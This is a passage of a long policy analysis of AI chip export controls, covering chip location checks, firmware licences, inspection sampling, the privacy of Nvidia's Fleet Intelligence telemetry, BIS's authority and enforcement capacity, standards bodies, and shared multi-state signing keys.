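| Smuggling ring | Signed location reports, if somebody follows up the chips that fall silent | Delivered chips, to see that they work and are still there |
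| Covert billion-dollar project | Refusal to sell, and limits on rental | Data centres, warehouses and randomly chosen chips |
| State that secretly breaks an agreement | Outside monitoring devices and seals, after further testing | Seals, sample chips, factories and undeclared sites |
| State that breaks an agreement openly | Refusal to sell, or keeping the chips in another country | Nothing, because it can send the inspectors home |

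A firmware licence could be worth adding against smuggling rings even if somebody eventually defeats it, because a year's delay reduces the chips' value, as it did for miners. But a ring's customers could all share one piece of unlocking software, so an authoriser should not relax its checks on buyers because the lock exists. Against a covert project, only a lock that requires separate work on each chip would add much protection, and nobody has built one.

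Physical inspection has to provide most of the assurance in the lower rows of the table, and sampling keeps it affordable. If a state declared a million chips and had secretly altered 10,000 of them (1%), inspectors who examined 230 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Petrie recommends taking a sample of chips apart and imaging them to look for changes made in the factory. If that destroyed all 230, replacing them would cost about $7 million at H100 prices.

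The calculation works only if the altered chips are on the list inspectors sample from. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking randomly chosen chips from factory to destruction and checking who holds each one and where. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to reconstruct the early part of that history from sales records, which would be hardest for the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company. Nvidia and governments presumably know more about those chips than the public does, but a state that wanted to hide 10,000 chips would look for them in that group.

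## What do these checks reveal about users, and could they reveal less?

Inspectors who can trace a chip from the factory to the scrapyard also learn who bought it, where it went and when it changed hands. Every check on AI hardware gives somebody this kind of information. Most of it comes from honest users, because smugglers avoid the checks when they can.

### What each check tells, and whom

| Check | Who learns something | What they learn | What they could infer |
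|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer (KYC) check | The cloud provider or chip seller | Identity documents, owners, intended use | Who finances a firm, and which business it plans to enter |
| Attestation | The chipmaker, or whoever runs the check | Each chip's key and firmware version | How many chips a firm has, and which run outdated firmware |
| Location check | Whoever runs the landmark servers | The greatest possible distance from each server | Where a firm is adding or moving capacity |
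| Operating licence | The authoriser | Which chips ask for renewal, and how often | How busy the chips are, and when a large project starts |
| Power and link monitoring | The cloud provider, or a monitor on the site | Electricity use and traffic between chips | Whether a firm is training a model or serving customers |
| Inspection of the work | The inspector | Job records, and sometimes code | The size of a model, the training method, the customers |

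A hospital group that opens a cloud account reveals little that isn't already in public registers. But a start-up that asks its provider for 2,000 chips to train a model, starting in March, discloses its plans to a possible competitor, since Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all rent out chips and develop their own models.

Licence renewals show how heavily a chip is used. If each licence covers 10^20 operations, an H100 at full speed needs a new one about every 28 hours, and one that is busy half the time needs one about every 56. An authoriser that saw 10,000 chips go from renewing every 56 hours to every 28 could infer that a large project had begun, without seeing any of the work.

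A few such facts can be enough to estimate the size of a training run. Someone who knew that Meta had run 16,384 H100s for 54 days, with their arithmetic circuits busy about half the time, could calculate:

16,384 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 4.7 million seconds × 0.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta published the same figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Many developers keep theirs secret because the figure helps rivals estimate what a model cost and how capable it is.

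BIS's former approval programme required customer lists that could have shown American officials which foreign ministries, banks and arms makers rented AI chips. Those customers would have had little say in whether officials saw this information.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use, combines several of these checks. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 facts that the agent, a program on each server, records about the machine. Many are routine, such as the number of processor cores. Others identify the equipment, including each AI chip's serial number, the machine's name on the network, its public and private internet addresses, and the hardware address of each network card. Nvidia gives a maintenance reason for every item, such as using serial numbers for warranty claims and replacements.

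The agent also regularly reports temperature, faults, power, memory use, traffic on the links between chips, and how busy each kind of arithmetic circuit is. It doesn't read prompts, models or code, and NVIDIA says it collects only machine telemetry and state data.

An observer can still infer something about the work from the readings. Nvidia explains that the 16-bit readings help engineers analyse training and running models, while the integer readings help them tune models compressed to run more efficiently. Weeks of heavy 16-bit arithmetic and link traffic would therefore suggest training, while integer work that rises every morning and falls every night would suggest a service with customers in one part of the world. Memory use gives a clue to a model's size, since one that fills 810 gigabytes across a group of chips could have about 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

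The list of machine facts doesn't include location. The closest substitute is the public internet address, which an operator can disguise by sending traffic through another country. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the guide to the agent's commands, an operator enrolling a server can also enter a "compute zone", a label for machines in the same place. Neither would satisfy an auditor who suspected the operator of lying, but a timed reply from the chip would be harder to fake.

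All these readings go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator sees them on a dashboard. A separate Nvidia service checks the attestation evidence and returns only a pass or a fail. The data isn't anonymous. Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* describes a sign-up process with a named account, a survey and an application that Nvidia must approve.

Other companies see a customer's data only if the customer's administrator invites them, according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*. An invited cloud provider gets slightly more hardware detail than other guests. The guide has no rule about access by Nvidia's own staff. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. But the data sits on servers Nvidia operates, so presumably only policy would stop Nvidia from looking at it. Nvidia says it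 will gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations to predict failures.

The customer can read the agent's source code, switch off some types of monitoring, and choose how long Nvidia's service keeps the data (365 days by default in NVIDIA's *Settings*). It can also remove a machine from the service, or run the agent offline so that the readings go only to local files.

Nvidia first described the service as opt-in, and most of these controls made sense on that basis. A neocloud that must enrol presumably could not withdraw its machines without breaking Nvidia's terms. It might still be able to send serial numbers and switch off the activity readings, but Nvidia has not said which data the requirement covers. The least intrusive route may be an inventory report, described in the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, that a customer can download with Nvidia's digital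 signature. An operator could give that report to BIS in an audit without sharing a year of power readings.

Some companies are willing to disclose data if it helps them or their customers get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers win approval. But the power and traffic readings come from the work of customers who rent chips from a neocloud, and those customers have not agreed to disclose data in exchange for chips.

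### Does tracking location endanger users?

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks leave privacy intact. A timing check gives a chip's position to within about 50 miles and reveals nothing about the models or data on it. Companies would hold the results, and agencies would get no live feed. The group also points out that operators already record far more about their chips, including power patterns that could reveal training schedules.

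Hoefer argues that any tracking system would immediately become a target for attackers, and that its records would together form a worldwide map of sensitive sites.

The CAIS Action Fund is right that the answer itself reveals little. A circle of 50 miles around Singapore takes in the whole city-state and the data centres of Johor, which trade journalists have already written about. Hoefer's worry applies more to the records behind the answer. Fleet Intelligence checks machines against Nvidia's list of known security flaws and displays their firmware and driver versions. Someone who broke into an operator's account could get a list of its machines, their network addresses and their unfixed flaws. Version 1.6 let customers' own programs reach all the data over the internet and added a firewall and limits on the number of requests, so Nvidia evidently expects attacks.

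Leaving the data with companies also protects users less than it might seem to, because an American court can order a company to hand over its records. On its own, a yes-or-no answer about a chip's region reveals very little about an honest operator. Most of the privacy risk comes from storing that answer with serial numbers, addresses and activity readings.

### The Clipper chip and the Pentium III

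Critics of the Chip Security Act compare it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. The encryption method was secret.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that callers could prevent police from decrypting their calls. Each call carried a field that let police identify the chip and recover the key for that call, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that field. After about 65,000 attempts, a caller could produce a false field that the receiving chip would accept. The flaw hurt the government's case, but weak demand probably mattered more. The scheme was voluntary, and buyers had no reason to choose a phone the government could listen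 to when they could get encryption without government access. Within a few years the government had abandoned the scheme.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that location software could not read anyone's data, needs no new hardware and would work in the open. This is a fair answer for location checks but a weaker one for operating licences, because officials would hold keys that affect every chip. Those keys would stop machines, though, rather than decrypt messages.

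Intel's dispute was only about identification. In January 1999 it announced that every Pentium III processor would have a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. It promoted the number for safer online shopping and for companies that wanted to track their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days because websites could have used the number to follow a person from site to site. Intel agreed to supply the feature switched off, but the German magazine *c't* then reported that software could switch it back on, making the concession much less reassuring. Intel left the number out of the Pentium 4 the following year.

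In both disputes, ordinary buyers gained little from the feature and could buy a product without it. Data-centre owners accept serial numbers on AI chips partly because they want them for repairs and stock lists. An AI chip may serve thousands of people, so its number doesn't identify any one of them. Buyers of AI chips also have less choice, since few other chips match Nvidia's.

### Answers that disclose less

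The simplest way to protect a user's privacy is to send the regulator a conclusion without the measurements behind it. Suppose BIS asks whether a certain chip is still in Malaysia. A checking service times the chip's replies to several servers, signs a statement that the chip was inside the permitted region on 5 December 2026, and deletes the times. BIS learns only that fact, but it has to trust the service, which briefly holds the times. Nvidia's attestation service works in a similar way when it returns only a pass or a fail. Signed statements about a chip's region so far exist only in draft standards and early products.

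Group signatures hide which chip is answering. For example, 10,000 chips sold to approved buyers could each hold a different secret key, while one public key checks the signatures of all of them. When an auditor sends a random number and a chip signs it, the auditor learns that one of the 10,000 replied, but not which one.

One chip could then answer a thousand times and pose as a thousand chips. To prevent this, each chip adds a tag to its signature:

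tag = H(month)^x

The chip computes each month's tag from its secret, x, and the name of the month. A function, H, first turns the name into a large number in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work back from the tag to x. The chip also proves that it used its real secret. If it answers twice in December, it gives the same tag both times, so the auditor counts it once. Its January tag looks unrelated, so nobody can follow the chip from month to month.

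The standard for security chips in PCs has included such a scheme, called direct anonymous attestation, since the early 2000s, but few services use it. Intel built a similar scheme into its processors to attest protected areas of memory, then retired that service in 2025 in favour of certificates for individual processors. Nvidia also certifies each AI chip separately, so anonymous attestation for AI chips remains a proposal.

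A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without giving any other information. It could help a cloud company show that it supplies less than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted customers without revealing how much each one rents. Suppose three customers rent 2 million, 3 million and 4 million:

1. For each customer, the company picks a secret random number r and gives the auditor c = g^v × h^r, where v is the amount rented and g and h are fixed public numbers. The result hides v, but the company can't later claim that it stood for a different amount.
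2. The auditor multiplies the three results. Because exponents add, the product is g^9,000,000 × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃), a sealed version of the total, which the auditor still can't read.
3. The company proves that the sealed total is no more than 12,000,000. It also proves that none of the three amounts is negative, since an invented customer with minus 5 million would bring the total down.

The cryptocurrency Monero uses this method to hide the size of payments. For AI chips it is only a proposal, and it would not stop the company from leaving out a fourth customer. To catch that, the auditor would need signed totals from the chips themselves, or customers would need a way to check that the company had counted them. Proofs about a whole training run are much harder than proofs about a sum, and Ansari lists them among the mechanisms that still need research.

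A sealed device can replace some of the mathematics with hardware that both sides have examined. For example, a hospital could feed its job records into a box that checks whether any job changed a model's parameters, then lights a green or red lamp. The inspector would see only the lamp. A lamp is safer than a signed digital message because a dishonest manufacturer could hide data in the random-looking parts of a signature. American, Russian and British researchers built prototypes of such devices to check nuclear warheads without revealing their design, but no treaty has put one into routine use. For AI chips, the idea exists only in proposals such as flexHEG, the tamper-proof unit that would sit beside each chip.

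An inspector who can choose the questions can learn precise details from yes-or-no answers. Asking "Are there more than 500,000 chips?", then "More than 250,000?" if the answer is no, and so on, would reveal the exact size of any cluster of up to a million chips in 20 questions, because 2^20 is just over a million. An inspector who could keep redrawing the permitted region could locate a building the same way. The two sides therefore have to fix the questions, and how often anyone may ask them, before the device is sealed.

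### Conflicts that remain

Anonymity makes it harder to withdraw one company's permission. If an authoriser had been issuing licences to anonymous members of a group of 10,000 chips when BIS blacklisted Speedmatrix, it could not have told which chips to refuse. It could appoint someone who could unmask signatures, but that person would hold much the same position as the agencies that kept the Clipper keys. It could also publish tags from barred chips and require every other chip to prove that its secret had not produced them. Every lawful chip would then need a separate small proof for each tag at each check, or 50,000 proofs for a list of 50,000 tags.

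It would be more practical for group membership to expire every month. Each company would identify itself to renew, and its chips would answer checks anonymously in between. Speedmatrix could have kept operating for up to 30 days after the blacklisting, and the authoriser would still know how many chips each company had. These drawbacks seem acceptable for most purposes, but not in an emergency where the authoriser needs to stop particular machines the same day.

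Coarse answers also hide signs of evasion. Suppose a chip's fastest reply to a server in Singapore rose from 1 millisecond to 12 overnight. Both times would pass the 13-millisecond test, but an investigator who saw the change would ask whether somebody had moved the chip. An official told only that the chip was "inside the permitted region" would not notice it. Anonymous yes-or-no answers would also have hidden the gap in Megaspeed's inventory, unless each chip had sent a tag that auditors could count.

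The company that runs the checks could keep the exact times for a limited period and open them only when there is credible evidence of diversion. The Chip Security Act, as the CAIS Action Fund describes it, takes a similar approach. This approach requires someone to keep the kind of record Hoefer worries about. A short retention period would limit the damage from a break-in, but it would also help a smuggler whom nobody suspected until the records were gone.

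Rules about workloads conflict most directly with secrecy. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and a cloud provider that relies on the exemption needs to know that its customer runs one. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider must rely on the customer's word and on patterns of power use and traffic, and those patterns produce many false alarms.

Attestation can reduce what these checks reveal, because an inspector can approve a program once and the machine can then prove that it is running that program without showing the data. This could work for a hospital that uses the same scanning model all year, but a research laboratory that changes its code every day would need either constant approvals or an inspector it trusted to read the code.

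## Who should write these standards, and who should enforce them?

Writing and enforcing these standards involves four jobs: choosing the inspectors, deciding what they look for, setting how chips report, and deciding what happens to companies that don't meet the standards. A laboratory that lets an inspector read its code has to trust whoever chose the inspector. People often reduce all four jobs to the question of whether the US government or Nvidia should be in charge.

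| Job | What it involves | Who does it for Nvidia's chips now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Deciding whom to bar, from what, and above which threshold | The US government, with extra conditions from Nvidia |
| Writing the technical specification | Fixing how a chip proves its identity, firmware or location | Mostly Nvidia, partly standards bodies |
| Holding the keys | Signing firmware, device certificates and perhaps one day operating licences | Nvidia; nobody issues operating licences |
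| Punishing breaches | Investigating, fining, blacklisting, cutting off supply | BIS and the US Justice Department; sellers and cloud companies, by refusing business |

An organisation can be a good choice to write these standards but a poor choice to enforce them, or vice versa. Its suitability for each job depends on how well it understands chips and data centres, what it gains from strict or lax limits, who can overrule it, and whether foreign governments and customers will accept it.

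### The authors of the November 2026 rule

BIS issued the rule on remote access, but its announcement said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

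WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. They did disagree earlier about Megaspeed. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative's office had supported blacklisting the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent referred questions about it to Commerce, which he said "has the pen".

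The Treasury has learned a lot about blacklists and hidden ownership from decades of running financial sanctions, but BIS has more experience with chips and with its own regulations. Lawyers complain that the rule leaves terms such as "significant volume" undefined. The drafters' inexperience with export law could explain this, though haste would explain it just as well.

Accountability is the larger worry. Companies have 60 days after publication to comment on the rule, but their comments go to BIS, which says it did not decide the rule's contents. American courts have held that the NSC is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders may never learn why its staff chose 12 million TPP.

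The rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places. BIS can do this by letter, without publishing a change to the regulations. This is quick and avoids warning smugglers, but competitors of a company that gets a letter may not know the restriction exists.

### Did BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out computing power isn't obviously any of these, because the customer receives only results. BIS took that view in its 2009 opinion, reasoning that a provider of computing power ships nothing to the customer.

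BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the agency's licensing and enforcement powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale treats BIS's support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers.

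BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing chip controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The argument has some merit, because the new section requires a licence for sending chips to certain data centres, and BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them. Courts also tend to give little weight to a bill that Congress did not finish passing, since members may have proposed it to clarify a power that the agency already has.

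The argument is strong when a seller ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve Alibaba, but less convincing when a data centre signs a Chinese customer to use chips it already owns, because the chips don't move and BIS has to count the change of use as a transfer.

The weakest claim is that the older October 2023 rule already covered rented computing. That month, BIS wrote that Chinese companies might use rented computing to undermine its controls, and that it was still evaluating how to respond. Mondaq's legal commentary *Throwing Away The Toaster* concluded from this passage that the rules then in force did not cover renting. Operators could hardly have understood the rules better than BIS did.

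Challenging the rule in court would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the rulemaking procedures that other agencies must follow, and from the usual form of judicial review. A company could still argue that BIS had gone beyond the Act, but it would be suing an agency whose licences it needs.

Congress could settle the matter for the future. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, and TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia says it supports giving the remote-access rule an explicit basis in statute. A statute passed in December 2026 would probably not resolve what the older rule required of operators between 2023 and 2026.

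Some members of Congress want to go further and reduce the agency's discretion. The Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment that is moving alongside the two chip bills, names five Chinese companies in its text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. BIS could no longer take them off the list or approve their subsidiaries one by one. A list in a statute is harder to weaken by lobbying, but also harder to correct. Sensible limits on AI chips change with every chip generation, so Congress would do better to set the purpose, the powers and the appeals process in law and leave the numbers to an agency.

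### Can BIS enforce what it publishes?

In late November, RedState, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas. It said three or four at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after members of his regular security detail quit. The Commerce Department said the agents were assigned because of threats against Lutnick. Nobody has shown that the guard duty delayed a smuggling case, but in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

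The administration wants to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). The money would pay for 290 more agents and raise the number of export control officers, who are posted abroad to check on shipments, from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The request was still before Congress in late November.

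Those officers did about 88% of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. That is about 65 checks per officer, covering every kind of controlled export from machine tools to aircraft parts. Officers also need the host government's consent to enter a building. If a country blocks checks for 60 days, BIS's policy since 2022 has been to restrict companies there, which puts pressure on the government.

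Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few big cases explain much of the increase. Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Large companies with American assets can pay such fines, but a shell company in Malaysia has nothing to seize. Lutnick argued to Congress that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines, which raises the worry that a larger force might favor cases with large fines over cases against shell companies.

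Licensing is a separate bottleneck. In August, NPR reported in *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026) that some exporters had waited more than a year for decisions that BIS policy limits to 90 days. Current and former staff said Kessler personally screened every application. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, so even if BIS kept to its policy, an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the last.

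BIS is therefore well placed to write chip rules but, for now, poorly placed to run anything that needs quick answers. If an authoriser renewed operating licences every week, its head could not read each application. More agents would help with investigations, but nothing in the budget request addresses the licensing backlog. The Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, began reviewing the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026.

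### Nvidia as a rule-maker

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, 17 months before BIS blacklisted the company. A chipmaker can act without a vote between departments. It also knows which serial numbers it shipped and to whom, and it controls the firmware, so no other candidate has comparable technical competence.

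Nvidia's incentives are much worse. It earns more when it sells more chips, and a smuggled chip usually brings in as much as a lawful one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia described the diversion found by authorities and reporters as insignificant beside the capacity China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate, however, is that smuggled chips make up about a third of that capacity. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill that would have given American buyers priority, Eastland reported.

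According to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia's staff privately called chip tracking feasible while their trade association publicly doubted it. Lawmakers should therefore get advice on feasibility from engineers who, like CSET's researchers, don't work for the companies a mandate would bind.

Huang's position shows how a private gatekeeper can become compromised. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Since his resignation, outsiders have had to rely partly on Nvidia's own count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites.

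On 30 November Nvidia promised to apply the remote-access rule to GPU servers worldwide and to set up a team for national security and global intelligence, according to Martin. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reported that Nvidia had also limited the percentage of chips that cloud companies may rent out for Chinese AI. The article gave no figure or source, so the report needs confirmation. If it is correct, Nvidia has set an unpublished limit on the share of chips, while the government's limit is based on processing power.

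A customer that Nvidia refuses has no right to an explanation or an appeal. Few other chips match Nvidia's, so a mistaken refusal could put a small cloud company out of business.

### What a seller may control after the sale

The law also limits the conditions Nvidia can set. US competition law mostly lets a company choose its customers, but a dominant seller takes a legal risk if it uses that freedom to shut out rivals. Nvidia can probably require neoclouds to report where their chips are, but regulators would have an obvious case if it barred them from buying AMD chips. European law is stricter and requires a dominant company to have an objective reason for refusing supply. Obeying US export law might count as one, but a private policy stricter than that law would be harder to defend.

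In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken its competition law and the conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. The regulator didn't say which conduct it meant, but the conditions required Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. Refusing a sale because US law requires it could therefore break Chinese law.

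If Nvidia and AMD agreed on a common list of customers to refuse, they could face claims of an illegal boycott. They would be much safer from such claims if a government ordered both to refuse the same customers. This is a strong practical reason for governments to write the list, even where chipmakers apply it.

Nvidia can do little under patent law to control a chip it has sold. The printer company Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges on condition that buyers used them only once, then sued a firm that refilled and resold them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a sale ends the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever conditions the seller attached and whether the sale took place in the US or abroad.

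Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 chips to a company in Johor, which promises not to resell them and then sells them to a buyer in Shenzhen. Nvidia can sue the Johor company for breaking its promise. It generally can't sue the Shenzhen buyer for infringing its patents, and that buyer promised Nvidia nothing. Nvidia could keep more control by leasing chips, because it would still own them, or through its software, which it licenses instead of selling. That is why it put its ban on using consumer cards in data centres in the driver licence.

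US export rules apply to an H100 however many times it is resold and whoever holds it, whereas Nvidia's private conditions bind its direct customers. Those conditions work best as a quick supplement to a public rule.

Governments may also pressure a chipmaker that controls the signing keys to use them on their behalf. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it get into a dead attacker's iPhone, which would have required software signed by Apple. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recounts that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could rule. So nobody knows whether an American court could order Nvidia to sign firmware that disabled a foreign customer's chips.

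### Cloud providers and landlords

Cloud companies can see who pays for each account and can close it within minutes, so they are well placed to enforce penalties. Landlords can also act. In April 2026, seven months before Megaspeed was blacklisted, its landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware.

Each company in the chain loses revenue by refusing a customer, and in Johor the operator itself was under suspicion. The November rule is meant to correct this by making the chip supplier responsible for verifying the data centre's checks. That gives each company a reason to watch the next one, as long as some company in the chain has something to lose.

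The pressure can also lead honest providers to refuse lawful customers. Banks that fear fines for money laundering sometimes drop whole categories of customers, such as small charities that work in war zones. A cloud company has a similar incentive, because it faces penalties for serving a barred customer but none for turning away a lawful one. A Singapore start-up whose owners live in Beijing may find that every provider refuses to serve it, even if BIS would have said they could.

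Clear answers from BIS would reduce such refusals. But Commerce has been engaging less with industry as it stresses enforcement, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), so providers have to guess. Providers should apply a definition that a government has published, and customers they refuse should be able to ask that government for a ruling.

### Standards bodies

In a standards body, engineers agree on how products should work together. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that voluntary standards are the best practical way to govern AI because the participants have expertise, the standards can be revised quickly, and they cross borders more easily than laws.

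Some standards bodies are industry consortia, while others admit academics and civil society groups. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership. It works through mailing lists and three meetings a year, which anyone may join. People whose employers pay for their time and travel are still likely to do most of the work.

In 1988, the US Supreme Court ruled on a crude case of capture of a standards body. The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the companies could not claim immunity from competition law. A chip-security standard would attract similar efforts, since a requirement that one company already meets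 would require a year of design work from its rivals.

Work on attestation is well advanced. An IETF group started in 2019 and published a general architecture for remote attestation in January 2023. It added a format for the signed statements used in attestation in April 2025. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia released Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and protects the chip's identity. These standards serve cloud security in general, and a regulator could adopt them rather than write its own.

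Standards for location are less advanced. The 2025 format has a field for a device's position, but a signature shows only that the device reported that position, not that the position is correct. Richardson's 2026 draft adds a format for a location that someone else has verified. Anyone may submit such a draft to the IETF, so the IETF has not necessarily endorsed it. A regulator would also need to know how many landmark servers to use and how to treat a slow reply, which a format doesn't specify.

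Six years from the first meeting to a finished format is slow when chips change every year or two, even if it compares well with a treaty. Standards bodies also include the companies that a limit might target. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could lawfully discuss technology with its staff at standards meetings, so BIS wrote an exception in 2020. Chinese participation is useful for the specification itself, because Chinese buyers are more likely to trust a design that their own engineers helped review.

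A standards body should write the specification, and a law or a large buyer has to make it binding. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards are voluntary, and they think good institutional design can make up for it. That works for a message format, which companies adopt because they want their products to work together, but not for a cap on cluster size, because the operators it restricts would gain by ignoring it.

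### Foreign acceptance and the H20 dispute

Other governments have objected to American chip rules before. When Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a European Commission spokesman welcomed the decision, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them "second-tier", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The November 2026 rule has a similar effect on some friendly countries. Chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the status that lets foundries deliver their advanced chips without a licence unless BIS has already approved them individually, according to Holland & Knight.

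China's complaint is about the chips themselves. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

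Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published an article opposing back doors and kill switches. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The accusation that Nvidia's chips contained a hidden weakness suited the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so better evidence might not have changed the outcome. But Nvidia also had no quick way to prove its denial. An outsider can test a chip for known weaknesses but cannot easily show that its 80 billion transistors contain no hidden ones. Independent laboratories, open designs such as Caliptra, and letting buyers' own experts take apart sample chips would all help.

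An openly documented lock would be easier to inspect than a secret one, but it would also make the chips harder to sell. If Foster's planned licensing bill became law, Nvidia could no longer tell customers that its chips have no kill switch. Chinese buyers, and cautious buyers in Brazil or France, would then have a fair reason to refuse them. Export paperwork also causes problems abroad, but it doesn't give customers that reason.

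### Keys shared among states

The usual answer to this distrust is to make each licence depend on signatures from several governments. Counting keys isn't sufficient, because governments vote in blocs. Suppose two rival blocs have three states each:

| Key holders | Signatures needed | Can one bloc license chips alone? | Can one bloc stop every chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 + 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
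| 3 + 3 + 1 neutral | 4 | No | No |
| 3 + 3 + 3 neutral | 5 | No | No |

If there are n holders and the larger bloc has b of them, the number of signatures k must satisfy:

b < k ≤ n − b

No number works when the two blocs hold all the keys, since n − b is then no larger than b. Neutral holders make a solution possible, but they also decide every dispute between the blocs. With one neutral state, either bloc could prevail by stealing that state's key or by bribing or threatening its government. With three, a bloc has to win over two of them. It is hard to name three states that both Washington and Beijing would trust to decide these disputes.

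The internet's naming system already uses shared custody. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the key used to authenticate the system's top level, and volunteers from several countries help guard it. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must attend before staff can use the key, and ICANN streams the ceremonies. In 2022, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to withdraw Russia's internet domains.

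SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022 after the European Union prohibited it from serving them. Banks from around the world own SWIFT, but it has to obey Belgian and EU law. ICANN keeps its signing keys at two sites, both in the United States, so an American law could put it in the same position. To avoid this, the signing equipment for a shared chip key would need to be in several countries with independent legal systems.

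Some proposals do not use a common key. In 2023, Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify governments instead of companies. It would check whether a country's own regulators enforced agreed minimum standards, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that failed. But a country could pass, fill its data centres and then stop enforcing the standards. Nobody could then switch off the installed chips, and members could only withhold future ones.

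The flexHEG designers describe rules that several governments would have to sign before a chip accepted them, which could suit a treaty between rivals. US export controls don't need joint approval, since Washington has no reason to give China a vote on which Chinese companies it bars. The two uses require different holders of the signing keys, and a chip built for one would suit the other poorly.

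A treaty body would take time to set up. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first US proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to President Eisenhower's speech that started serious talks. Negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three more years, and bringing it into force took one more.

### Limiting the power to switch chips off

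Whoever could shut down most of the world's AI chips would have power over hospitals, banks and armies in other countries. Even a government that never used this power could gain from it, because others would negotiate knowing that it might. The safest course is not to create this power unless the danger it addresses is very large. Location reports and limits on new sales can deal with much of the smuggling problem without it.

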